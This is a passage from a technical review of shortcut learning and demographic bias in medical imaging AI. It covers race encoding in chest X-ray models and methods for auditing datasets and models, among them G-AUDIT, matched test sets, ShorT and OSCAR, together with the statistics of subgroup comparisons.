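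The gap for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, remained after resampling. On CheXpert, sensitivity was 78% for White patients, 80% for Asian patients and 72% for Black patients. The AUC was also slightly lower for Black patients, at 0.85 compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two groups, so the model was worse at ranking them. On MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was 80% for Black patients and 85% for White patients, but the AUC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. The model ranked Black patients just as well but gave them lower scores for effusion, so it produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Neither age nor prevalence explains these differences, and the study did not identify what does.

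### Encoded and used

A network encodes race if someone can recover race from its internal features. It uses race if its diagnoses would change without that information. The weights of the last layer determine which information reaches the output.

A network's features can contain race even when its diagnosis does not depend on race. For example, let *d* be a number that is high in ill patients and *r* a number that is high in one racial group, and suppose the network has two features, *d* + *r* and *d* − *r*. If the last layer adds them, it gets 2*d*, so race cancels out of the diagnosis. Subtracting the second feature from the first gives 2*r*, so race can still be recovered from them.

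Gichoya and colleagues had tested disease models by freezing all the layers except the last and training a new last layer to predict race. It succeeded even when race and disease were poorly correlated, and they wrote that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. In the example, this test would detect race perfectly in a model that makes no use of it. Glocker and colleagues showed that the problem is practical by running the same test on networks that could not have learned anything about race in patients. The AUCs for predicting race on CheXpert were:

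| What the frozen layers had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training on disease added almost no demographic information beyond what a network pre-trained on photographs already provided. The test can show that a model does not use demographic information, because information missing from the features cannot affect the output, but finding it in the features does not show whether the model uses it. The same uncertainty applies to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which used this kind of test on chest, eye and skin models and found demographic information in the features of all of them.

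Glocker and colleagues examined a network's 1,024 final features more directly, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. In the disease model, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. Race and sex showed no visible pattern along it, but younger patients were grouped near "no finding". They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at once. It detected disease about as well as the disease model, and the three kinds of information lay mostly along different directions, as they would if race and sex were of little use for detecting disease.

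That evidence is only suggestive. The statistical tests found some associations, including a shift in the effusion scores of Black patients, which is where the unexplained gap was. Glocker and colleagues caution that visual inspection could miss weak relationships. A stronger design would vary how much a model encodes an attribute and check whether its errors become more unequal. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* bases its method on this idea.

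### Foundation models

Foundation models are large pre-trained networks that developers reuse for many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. Its developers did not release the network, but they let outsiders send in images and receive the features the network computed from them.

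The team compared four pairs of groups (men and women, and each pair of the three racial groups) along the three main directions of the features, in twelve tests. Ten showed a significant difference in the foundation model, compared with four in an ordinary disease model trained on CheXpert. The team also built classifiers on the foundation model's features and measured their sensitivity minus their false positive rate on test data resampled for age, race and prevalence. Relative to each classifier's average over all groups, this score was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on effusion. The classifiers also performed worse overall than the ordinary model.

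Because of the resampling, age and prevalence are unlikely to explain these gaps. But the study covers one model, and the researchers knew too little about its training data to trace the cause. Differences between groups in both features and accuracy do not prove that one causes the other. The features may represent effusion less well in patients unlike those in the training data.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines newer models that learn from images paired with text. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%, and the gaps between age groups stood out from the others. Groups with higher underdiagnosis rates again had lower overdiagnosis rates. These models therefore also make unequal errors, but age and disease prevalence can produce the same pattern.

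Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, come closest to measuring use. They took 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and extracted features with several foundation models. For each patient attribute, they found the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, subtracted it and retrained the classifier. If the AUC for detecting disease falls, the classifier had been relying on that part. The averages over six models and ten X-ray findings were:

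| Attribute | AUC for predicting it from the features | Fall in disease AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to detect but among the least used. Removing age lowered the AUC by 0.012, so the models relied on age, as the principal component analysis had suggested. In general, the classifiers depended most on attributes that were strongly associated with the findings in the hospital's own data.

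The models' accuracy still differed by race. The gap between the best and worst AUC among White, Black, Asian and other patients averaged 0.069 over nine models. Removing race from the features of the six main models changed their gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079. Part of the gap is probably due to chance, because noise in the four estimates would produce a gap even if the models were equally accurate for every group. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

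This is good evidence that a simple classifier on frozen features can perform unequally across racial groups while making almost no linear use of race. The finding may not hold for the models that hospitals buy, because developers commonly retrain the whole network for its task, which can change both the features and the weights. The data also came essentially from one Boston hospital, apart from a limited check on CheXpert. The method removes only linear traces, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When Kim and colleagues tried a non-linear method on five attributes, sex and race were still the two least used, with about a fifth of the effect of heart failure.

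### Whether a model blind to race would be fair

If a developer managed to remove all information about race from a model's features, the features would have the same distribution in every racial group. The model's outputs would too, so it would flag the same share of patients in each group.

In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients' X-rays had an effusion label. If the blind model flagged 27% of each group's X-rays, at least 110 of every 1,000 X-rays from Black patients would be false alarms, even if it caught every case. If it flagged 16% of each, it would miss at least 110 cases in every 1,000 X-rays from White patients. Some of the difference in prevalence may come from the labels, but if any of it is real, a fully blind model must make such errors.

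Petersen and colleagues also concluded that, in medical imaging generally, removing demographic information from a network's features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Glocker and colleagues note that a fair model may sometimes need information about group membership. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that race can be removed from medical images, and recommend auditing models by race, sex and age instead.

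## Testing datasets and models for shortcuts

Most of the shortcuts in the pneumonia, hip-fracture and COVID-19 studies came from scanners, wards and metal markers, which an audit by race, sex and age does not cover. Auditors therefore need a way to identify the attributes of a dataset that could serve as shortcuts, which they can do before anyone trains a model. They also need tests of whether a trained model relies on those attributes.

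### Utility and detectability

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a method for auditing datasets. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow et al., 2023) introduced it for medical images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. Both versions give each recorded attribute separate scores for utility and detectability.

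Utility is how much an attribute tells about the label. The measure is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. In the two-hospital example, 30% of A's patients and 2% of B's have pneumonia. Overall prevalence is 16%, so the label's entropy is 0.63 bits. The entropy is 0.88 bits within A and 0.14 within B, an average of 0.51. Knowing a patient's hospital therefore removes 0.12 bits, about a fifth of the uncertainty. The Johns Hopkins team rescales the result so that 0 is the value expected by chance and 1 means that the attribute matches the label perfectly.

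Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. The auditors divide the data into parts and, for each part, train a network on the others to predict the attribute. Every image then gets a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true attribute. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it is both detectable and related to the task label.

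Measured detectability can be misleadingly high when an artifact is correlated with the diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this by assigning an imaginary tag to 7,387 unaltered photographs of skin lesions, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to predict the tag did well above chance because they had learned to recognise malignancy and guessed the tag from that. The researchers corrected for this by holding the diagnosis fixed when they measured the shared information. Within each diagnosis the tag was random, and the corrected detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

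The correction suits tasks in which the disease shapes the image. If the image determines the label, as when a doctor rates a photograph, the label can be a collider between the image and the attribute. Holding the label fixed would then create a false association, as in the example of broken ribs and pneumonia. Drenkow and colleagues leave out the correction in such cases, so an auditor has to decide the causal direction between image and label before measuring anything.

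The correction reduces sensitivity only slightly. When Pavlak and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to some images, the corrected detectability was 0.997. With a standard deviation of 0.01 it was only 0.05, although a network could still pick out the noisy images with an AUC of 0.71. An attribute can therefore have a low detectability score even if a network can detect it moderately well. They also tested 36 combinations of artifact and bias strength, and the procedure flagged 32 as visible. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which barely affected the diagnostic models.

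### What the dataset audits found

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
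| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size have nothing to do with skin, but they can reveal the clinic and the camera. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that mixes pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic that use different cameras. The team resized every picture to the same dimensions before the audit, but networks could still predict the original height and width, probably from other traces of the camera or clinic.

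If an attribute and a label each divide the patients in half, even a utility of 0.052 means that the two match in about 63% of patients, compared with 50% by chance. To measure how much performance a model can lose at a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues add a synthetic mark to the data that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The mark at first matches the label in every patient, and they then flip it in a random share of patients to lower its utility. They train a diagnostic model at each utility level and test it twice, first on images with the same association as in training, and then on images in which every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the worst-case loss, which was about 0.2 at the utility of year and image size.

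That figure is not a forecast, because no real clinic reverses an association completely. It is not a strict upper limit either, because the method scores each attribute separately. For example, lesions photographed with one camera might be mostly malignant in men and mostly benign in women, with the opposite pattern for the other camera. Camera and sex could then each have a utility of zero, because neither predicts the label alone, even though together they predict it well.

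The zero for skin colour means that skin colour could not serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis in these data. A model may still perform worse on dark skin if the dataset contains few examples of it, and utility does not measure that.

The second audit covered 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to decide whether a phrase such as "the patient claims" was stigmatising, in three themes: credibility, compliance and appearance. For compliance and appearance, the note's clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still produce unequal errors by race and sex, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. For credibility, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other themes. An earlier study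 of the same records found that models trained on the credibility theme encoded sex. G-AUDIT's low utility score suggests that sex would have helped them little with the task.

For the third audit, Drenkow and colleagues used 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Ventilator use and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. The worst-case loss for some attributes was as much as 0.2, as with the skin lesions.

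A high score does not establish whether a model should use an attribute. A ventilator, for example, indicates severe illness, so it could reasonably help a model predict death, but it also reflects a doctor's decision. Drenkow and colleagues say that someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a reasonable feature or a flaw in the data. Pavlak and colleagues made that judgement in advance for HAM10000, another skin-lesion collection. They set aside age, sex and place on the body as clinically relevant and ranked the other attributes. The source of the images ranked first, ahead of skin colour, rulers and surgical ink.

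This kind of audit is needed only once for each dataset and task, whereas model tests must be repeated for every new model. But high scores show only that a shortcut is available, not whether a network will use it.

### Matched test sets

A matched test set is resampled so that diseased and healthy patients have the same distribution of a suspected confounder. In the two-hospital example, 3,000 patients with pneumonia were at A and 200 at B, a ratio of 15 to 1. To give the healthy patients the same ratio, an auditor keeps all 7,000 at A and draws 467 of the 9,800 at B. The AUC of the model that detects only the hospital then falls from 0.76 to 0.5, and the AUC of the network that combines the hospital with real lung signs falls from 0.89 to 0.77. A network that used only the lung signs would score 0.80 on both sets, so only the matched set correctly ranks it above the network that also uses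 the hospital.

Testing a model on matched data is easy because it requires no retraining and no access to the model's weights. A large fall in performance shows that the model depended on the matched variables or on something correlated with them. A small fall suggests only that the model did not depend heavily on those variables, which is why matching on age and sex did not reveal the other confounders used by Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture classifier.

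Matching can also make a good model look bad. If a disease is really more common in older patients, a model that uses age correctly will have a lower AUC on an age-matched test set. And a matched set no longer resembles the patients at either hospital, so predictive values measured on it don't apply in practice.

A related design uses a test set with equal numbers of every combination of disease and attribute, and compares accuracy across the combinations. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) used it in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* to test networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without were men. For one type of network, accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, compared with 12 points after training on balanced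 data.

They did the same for tumours in lymph-node tissue, with the medical centre as the attribute. The gap was 40 points after confounded training and still 28 points after nearly balanced training, so most of the 40-point gap probably has another cause, such as slides from some centres being harder to read. An auditor who saw only the 40-point gap could easily blame all of it on a shortcut, so it helps to compare the model with one trained on balanced data.

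### Masking or removing the suspect region

If a network relies on a marker, hiding the marker should change its output. Sourget and colleagues used a version of this test when they blanked out the lungs in X-rays, as did Winkler and colleagues when they cropped images of inked moles. An auditor only needs to run the model on edited images. A change in the output shows that the region, or the edit itself, affects the model.

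When hiding part of an image changes a network's output, it is hard to tell whether the network relied on that part or reacted to the blank rectangle, which looks like nothing in the training data. One safeguard is to also hide random areas of the same size and see whether they have the same effect.

Achara and colleagues hid an eighth of each image, choosing blocks that their method had linked to the attribute, blocks that it had linked to the disease, or random blocks. Hiding the disease blocks generally hurt performance the most, which suggests that the method had found evidence the networks used. Hiding the attribute blocks often left accuracy unchanged, as one would hope, but it narrowed the gap between groups on chest X-rays and widened it on lymph-node tissue. Achara and colleagues regard such masking tests as inconclusive because the edited images differ from the training images.

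A negative result is also weak evidence if the clue appears in many places, as traces of the hospital system did in the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied.

### Reading the attribute from the model's features

The work on race in chest X-rays fitted a small classifier, called a probe, to a frozen model's features. It showed that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Comparing two models trained for the same task shows how misleading a probe can be.

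Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which all but 25 of 5,000 patients with fluid were women and all but 25 of 5,000 without it were men. They trained another on data with equal numbers of each combination of sex and diagnosis. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the worst-performing combination was much lower with the first network. A probe predicted sex almost equally well from the two networks' internal representations, with AUCs of 0.92 for the first and 0.91 for the second. In a second type of network the difference was larger, 0.88 against 0.76. An auditor with only one of these AUCs could not have told whether that network relied on sex.

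Failing to find an attribute in a model's features is more informative than finding it, provided the probe is good enough to detect it. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 13 methods for detecting attributes in the features of chest X-ray networks. Linear probes found sex but missed race, while several other methods flagged both. Kim and colleagues recovered race with a linear method from a far larger set of X-rays, so the linear probes may have missed it partly because of the sample size or the detection threshold.

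The other methods can raise false alarms and disagree with one another. *SHORTKIT-ML* ran 12 of them on random numbers containing no shortcut, and three reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. With those three methods excluded, only two to five of the remaining ten flagged sex, age or race in the real X-ray data, which the paper calls moderate agreement.

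### Shortcut testing

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* introduces ShorT, a method that goes beyond probing by changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute. If the model uses the attribute as a shortcut, the gap in its errors between groups should widen or narrow as the encoding changes.

The procedure, for fluid around the lungs and age, was as follows:

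1. Give the network a second output that predicts the patient's age, with both outputs fed by the same shared layers.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them discard it.
3. Train many versions with different factors. The researchers used 25 factors and five random starts, which made 125 networks.
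4. Freeze each network and measure how well a probe can predict age from its features.
5. Measure how much each network's sensitivity and false positive rate change with age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5.

The researchers varied the link between age and disease in the NIH X-rays to check that the test responds to it. The correlation is between unfairness and the probe's error in predicting age, measured in years, so a negative value means that networks encoding more age were less fair.

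| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Association strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Association removed | about 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

Comparing networks across datasets also showed that the probe alone reveals little about how much a network's error rates vary with age. Among networks where the probe could predict a patient's age from the features to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on data with the strengthened association.

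The same test detected a shortcut through race in a model that identifies enlarged hearts on CheXpert (correlation 0.47, using a measure that rises as the model encodes race more strongly). Some versions of the model were fairer than the original with no loss of AUC.

An acne classifier gave a different result. Acne patients in its data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its error rates differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Varying how strongly the network encoded age did not systematically change these differences. The researchers concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause and suggested others, such as acne looking different in older people or the quality of the labels. That is plausible, but the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The two results were classified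 differently mainly because one fell just inside the usual significance limit and the other just outside. A safer conclusion is that the test found no clear sign of a shortcut for acne.

ShorT needs patients' attributes, the training data and enough computing power to train many networks, so a buyer cannot run it without the developer's cooperation. It also fails if the factors in step 2 don't produce a wide range of encoding, or if some groups are too small for reliable error rates. Because ShorT tests newly trained networks, a positive result shows that the training data and method tend to produce a shortcut, but doesn't measure how strongly the network on sale relies on it.

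### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows the same patient with one thing changed. If nothing else differs, that change must have caused any change in the model's output. Winkler and colleagues came close to this by photographing the same moles before and after marking them with ink. Pavlak and colleagues could do it exactly because they inserted the artifacts themselves. They compressed some training images, mostly of malignant lesions, and then tested the models on images where only the benign lesions were compressed. As the association between compression and malignancy in the training data grew stronger, the models' AUC fell below 0.5.

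Researchers can train a generative model, a network that learns to produce data, to estimate how a brain scan would have looked at another hospital with every other detail the same. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, applied this approach to a network that detects Parkinson's disease on MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites. They used the generative model to change the network's internal features instead of the image. Removing the part due to the site lowered the AUC for Parkinson's from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing the part due to sex changed it by only 0.004.

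If the generative model separated each attribute cleanly from the disease, the network gained about 0.09 of AUC from recognising the site and almost nothing from sex. That condition is hard to check. If one site treats patients with more advanced Parkinson's, removing site information could also remove signs of the disease, and the drop in AUC would overstate the shortcut. An auditor can at least check edited images for unwanted changes, such as the hazier lungs that DeGrave and colleagues' image generator produced along with the altered markers.

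### Saliency maps, OSCAR and shortcut groups

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the model's output, usually calculated by working backwards from the output through the network's layers. If the map for a pneumonia prediction is brightest over a metal marker, the model may be using the marker as a shortcut.

Saliency maps are less useful when they look reasonable, because a bright patch over the lungs may mean that the model is using signs of disease or scanner noise in the same pixels. People also cannot recognise a clue that they cannot see, such as a scanner's field strength. Auditors who review maps one image at a time are more likely to remember the striking ones.

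OSCAR, from Achara and colleagues' 2025 paper, uses the maps in a statistical test. It compares the model under audit with a reference model trained for the same disease on data balanced for the attribute, and with a model trained to predict the attribute. For every test image, the auditor produces a map from each model, divides it into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. The auditor then takes each block's median rank over all images, which gives one list of ranks per model.

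Chest X-ray models tend to agree on much of the image whatever they predict, so the raw similarity between their lists is not very informative. The auditor therefore removes the part of the audited model's list that the reference model's list predicts, does the same for the attribute model's list, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means that the audited model departs from the reference in the same places as the attribute model. The auditor then shuffles the blocks randomly 10,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce a correlation at least as high.

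For the X-ray network trained almost only on women with fluid and men without it, this correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions to this pattern in the training data to 40%. For a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, trained mostly on healthy women and ill men, the correlation reached 0.89. The probe's AUC hardly changed between the confounded and the balanced X-ray data, so OSCAR comes closer than the probe to measuring how much a network relies on sex.

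Those training sets were extreme, however. In routine hospital data, the association between sex and disease is usually much weaker, and the experiments give little reason to expect a clear signal there. Networks can also rely on the same location for different clues. Fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, where breast tissue casts its shadow, so a network could be looking there for either one. OSCAR also needs the images to be aligned with one another, which is true of chest X-rays and registered brain scans but not of photographs of moles taken at any angle.

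Averaging over a dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. The same team's 2026 method keeps each image's maps separate and sorts them into recurring patterns called shortcut groups. On chest X-rays, evidence linked to sex lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while evidence linked to disease lay over the lungs. Some patterns appeared almost only in images of women and others almost only in images of men.

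The team then used the patterns to decide which images a person should inspect. They calculated each pattern's error rate on half of the test set and used those rates to rank the other half by expected error. In every dataset, the top fifth of the ranked images contained well over a fifth of the errors. The ranking helps an auditor with limited time, but it does not prove that the shortcut caused the errors, because an image can be hard for other reasons.

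### What each test needs

| Test | Attribute labels | Access to the model | Retraining | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and detectability | Yes | None | Networks that predict each attribute | Which attributes could serve as shortcuts |
| Matched test set | Yes | Outputs | None | Whether performance depended on the matched variables |
| Masking a region | No, but someone must choose the region | Outputs | None | Whether the region affects the output |
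| Probe | Yes | Internal features | A small classifier | Whether the model encodes the attribute |
| ShorT | Yes | Full training set-up | Many versions of the model | Whether encoding the attribute makes errors less equal |
| Counterfactual, edited by hand | No, but someone must choose the edit | Outputs | None | How much the edited feature changes the output |
| Counterfactual, generated | Yes | Outputs, or features if the edit is there | A generative model | How much performance depends on the attribute, if the edit is clean |
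| Saliency map | No | Weights | None | Where to look for a clue |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Yes | Weights | A reference model and an attribute model | Whether the model favours the same regions as an attribute detector |

The choice of test often depends on how much access the tester has. A developer can run all of the tests, but a hospital that buys a finished product can usually run only those that need just the model's outputs. Of these, a matched test set is probably the most useful, because it measures diagnostic performance directly and does not alter the images. However, it controls only for the variables the hospital can match on.

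### Attributes that nobody recorded

Most of the tests in the table work only if someone has recorded the attribute. The others need someone to think of a region, choose an edit or recognise a clue on a map. G-AUDIT can detect a shortcut only if the dataset has a column for it. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically detect shortcuts that researchers had found by inspecting images, such as digital watermarks on X-rays and chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung. But the collapsed-lung dataset had no column for drains until a radiologist marked them by hand.

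An audit can find signs of an unrecorded attribute in recorded ones that are related to it. The ISIC audit had no column for the camera, but year and image size gave indirect evidence of it. This is a good reason to include every attribute that software can extract from the files automatically, such as dimensions, date, compression and manufacturer. These columns would have raised suspicion about several of the shortcuts in earlier sections. But they help only with shortcuts that vary with the equipment or the date. They would not reveal a ruler that doctors place beside worrying moles if all the images came from the same camera in the same year.

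Recorded attributes can also be too coarse. The SHORTKIT-ML researchers had so few patients in some groups of their MIMIC-CXR sample that they reduced race to "White" and "non-White", which they acknowledge could hide patterns specific to Black, Asian or Hispanic patients. Missing attributes cause a similar problem. Drenkow and colleagues dropped every skin image with a missing attribute, so their audit would have excluded a clinic that never recorded skin colour and missed any effect of that clinic's camera on the images.

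Tests that don't need attribute labels can detect some shortcuts nobody has recorded. For instance, blanking out the lungs in a chest X-ray can reveal that a network relies on something elsewhere in the image, even if nobody has identified what. This test can't reveal a shortcut inside the lungs, and an auditor still has to decide how much signal the rest of the body could legitimately provide. External validation can also reveal an unrecorded shortcut, provided that the new hospital's data lack it. Auditors can also measure performance by subgroup without labels by grouping patients according to the model's own features and looking for groups with many errors.

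A report of a clean audit should list the attributes the audit covered. Another team can check a finding such as "We found no reliance on age, sex or scanner model" and extend it by testing more attributes. An audit of only age and sex would have missed the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department, which Zech and colleagues found by looking at them.

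## Measuring performance by subgroup

An auditor with a list of suspect attributes can divide the test patients by each one and compare the model's errors between the groups. The result depends on choices the auditor makes beforehand, and many test sets have too few diseased patients in the smaller groups to support a firm conclusion.

### Choosing groups and measures

Auditors should choose the groups before they look at any results, because some group always looks worst. In *meval*, which describes free software for subgroup analysis, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against testing groups because they stand out in the results. This mistake is easy to make by accident with age bands. An auditor might try splitting patients at 50, 55, 60 and 65, then report only the split with the largest gap and leave out the other three tests.

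The performance measure should reflect the harm caused by errors. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) apply this principle to several clinical uses in *KAISEN*. A readmission score decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital. The underdiagnosis rate matters most here, because a missed patient goes home without help, while a false alarm wastes only a little of a nurse's time. For a sepsis alert, they recommend comparing underdiagnosis rates at a fixed rate of alarms, since staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. For a score that predicts death in hospital, a false alarm can also do serious harm, because it may prompt a premature conversation with the family about limiting treatment.

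Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, and positive predictive value are poor measures for comparing groups because both change with prevalence. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin-cancer model differed significantly between groups in accuracy but not in AUC. The differences in accuracy apparently arose because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others.

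Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, has a different flaw. It sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute gap between predicted and observed frequency in each bin. In a small group, each bin holds few patients, so observed frequencies differ from predictions by chance, and these gaps don't cancel out because they are averaged as absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model therefore tends to look worse calibrated in a small group than in a large one. Corrected versions exist, and Sutariya and Petersen's software includes one.

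### One threshold or several

Some of the chest X-ray models discussed earlier ranked patients equally well in two racial groups but had different error rates at the shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured how common this is. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, using nine publicly available pre-trained networks and 13 findings, and tested each at the two hospitals whose data record race. No classifier had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. The false positive rate at the shared threshold differed significantly between the racial groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps at these hospitals were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively.

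They compared the groups within each hospital because a racial gap in the pooled data could be a gap between hospitals. All 552 Hispanic patients in their test data came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other.

Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers examine each group's threshold before they retrain a model. Separate thresholds are not always the right fix, however, because a difference in prevalence produces unequal error rates even in a well-calibrated model. Checking calibration in each group helps show whether prevalence is the cause. If 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease in both groups, the scores are right and the gap in error rates comes from the mix of patients. If 20% have it in one group and 40% in the other, the scores are wrong, and the developer can recalibrate them.

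For each group, an audit should report error rates at the threshold the clinic will use, along with AUC and calibration.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Sensitivity depends only on the diseased patients, so a group of 800 with a prevalence of 5% supplies 40 useful cases. Suppose the model catches 36 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90%, and the Wilson formula gives a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. With p for the measured share, n for the number of diseased patients and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

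[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model catches 36 of 40 patients, the 95% Wilson interval is about 77% to 96%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small groups. If the model caught all 40 patients, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

Comparing two groups takes more patients, because both measurements are uncertain. For sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the number of diseased patients needed in each group is roughly

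n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real gap of this size four times in five.

| True sensitivities | Diseased patients per group | All patients per group, at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 | about 1,200 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | about 4,000 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 | about 13,600 |

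With only 40 diseased patients in each group, an auditor would detect a true gap in sensitivity between 90% and 80% about one time in four. The gap would have to be about 25 percentage points for the auditor to detect it 80% of the time. Adding patients to only one group helps little. If one group had 1,000 diseased patients and the other still had 40, the detectable gap would fall only to about 20 points.

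Roy and colleagues divided synthetic patients into groups in 15 ways, such as by income or housing, and examined the gaps between groups. The size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often it reached significance (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable with the data raised the correlation to 0.78. Whether a disparity is reported as significant therefore depends partly on how many patients are in each group.

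Developers can run into the same shortage of patients before they train a model. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a model for acute kidney injury for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of 511 from the example's data would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the disease.

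The count should also be of patients, not images. In one of Lotfinia and colleagues' test sets, 11,179 patients supplied 44,636 X-rays. Four X-rays of the same chest contain much less information than X-rays of four people, so to estimate how large a gap chance would produce, the researchers sampled patients at random and included all of each patient's images.

### Many comparisons and small groups

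If a model works equally well in 20 separate groups and an auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at 0.25%. The Holm version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods require more patients. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes about 370 diseased patients per group instead of 200.

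Reporting the gap between the best and worst groups doesn't avoid the problem. If four groups each have 40 diseased patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities, which could be mistaken for a serious disparity.

The shortage is severe for intersectional subgroups, which combine attributes, such as Black women over 80. These subgroups matter because the chest X-ray studies found that models usually missed disease more often in patients from two under-served groups than in patients from one. But two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 groups. A test set of 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence has 500 diseased patients, or about 12 per group if they are spread evenly. If the model catches 11 of the 12, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 65%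 to 99%.

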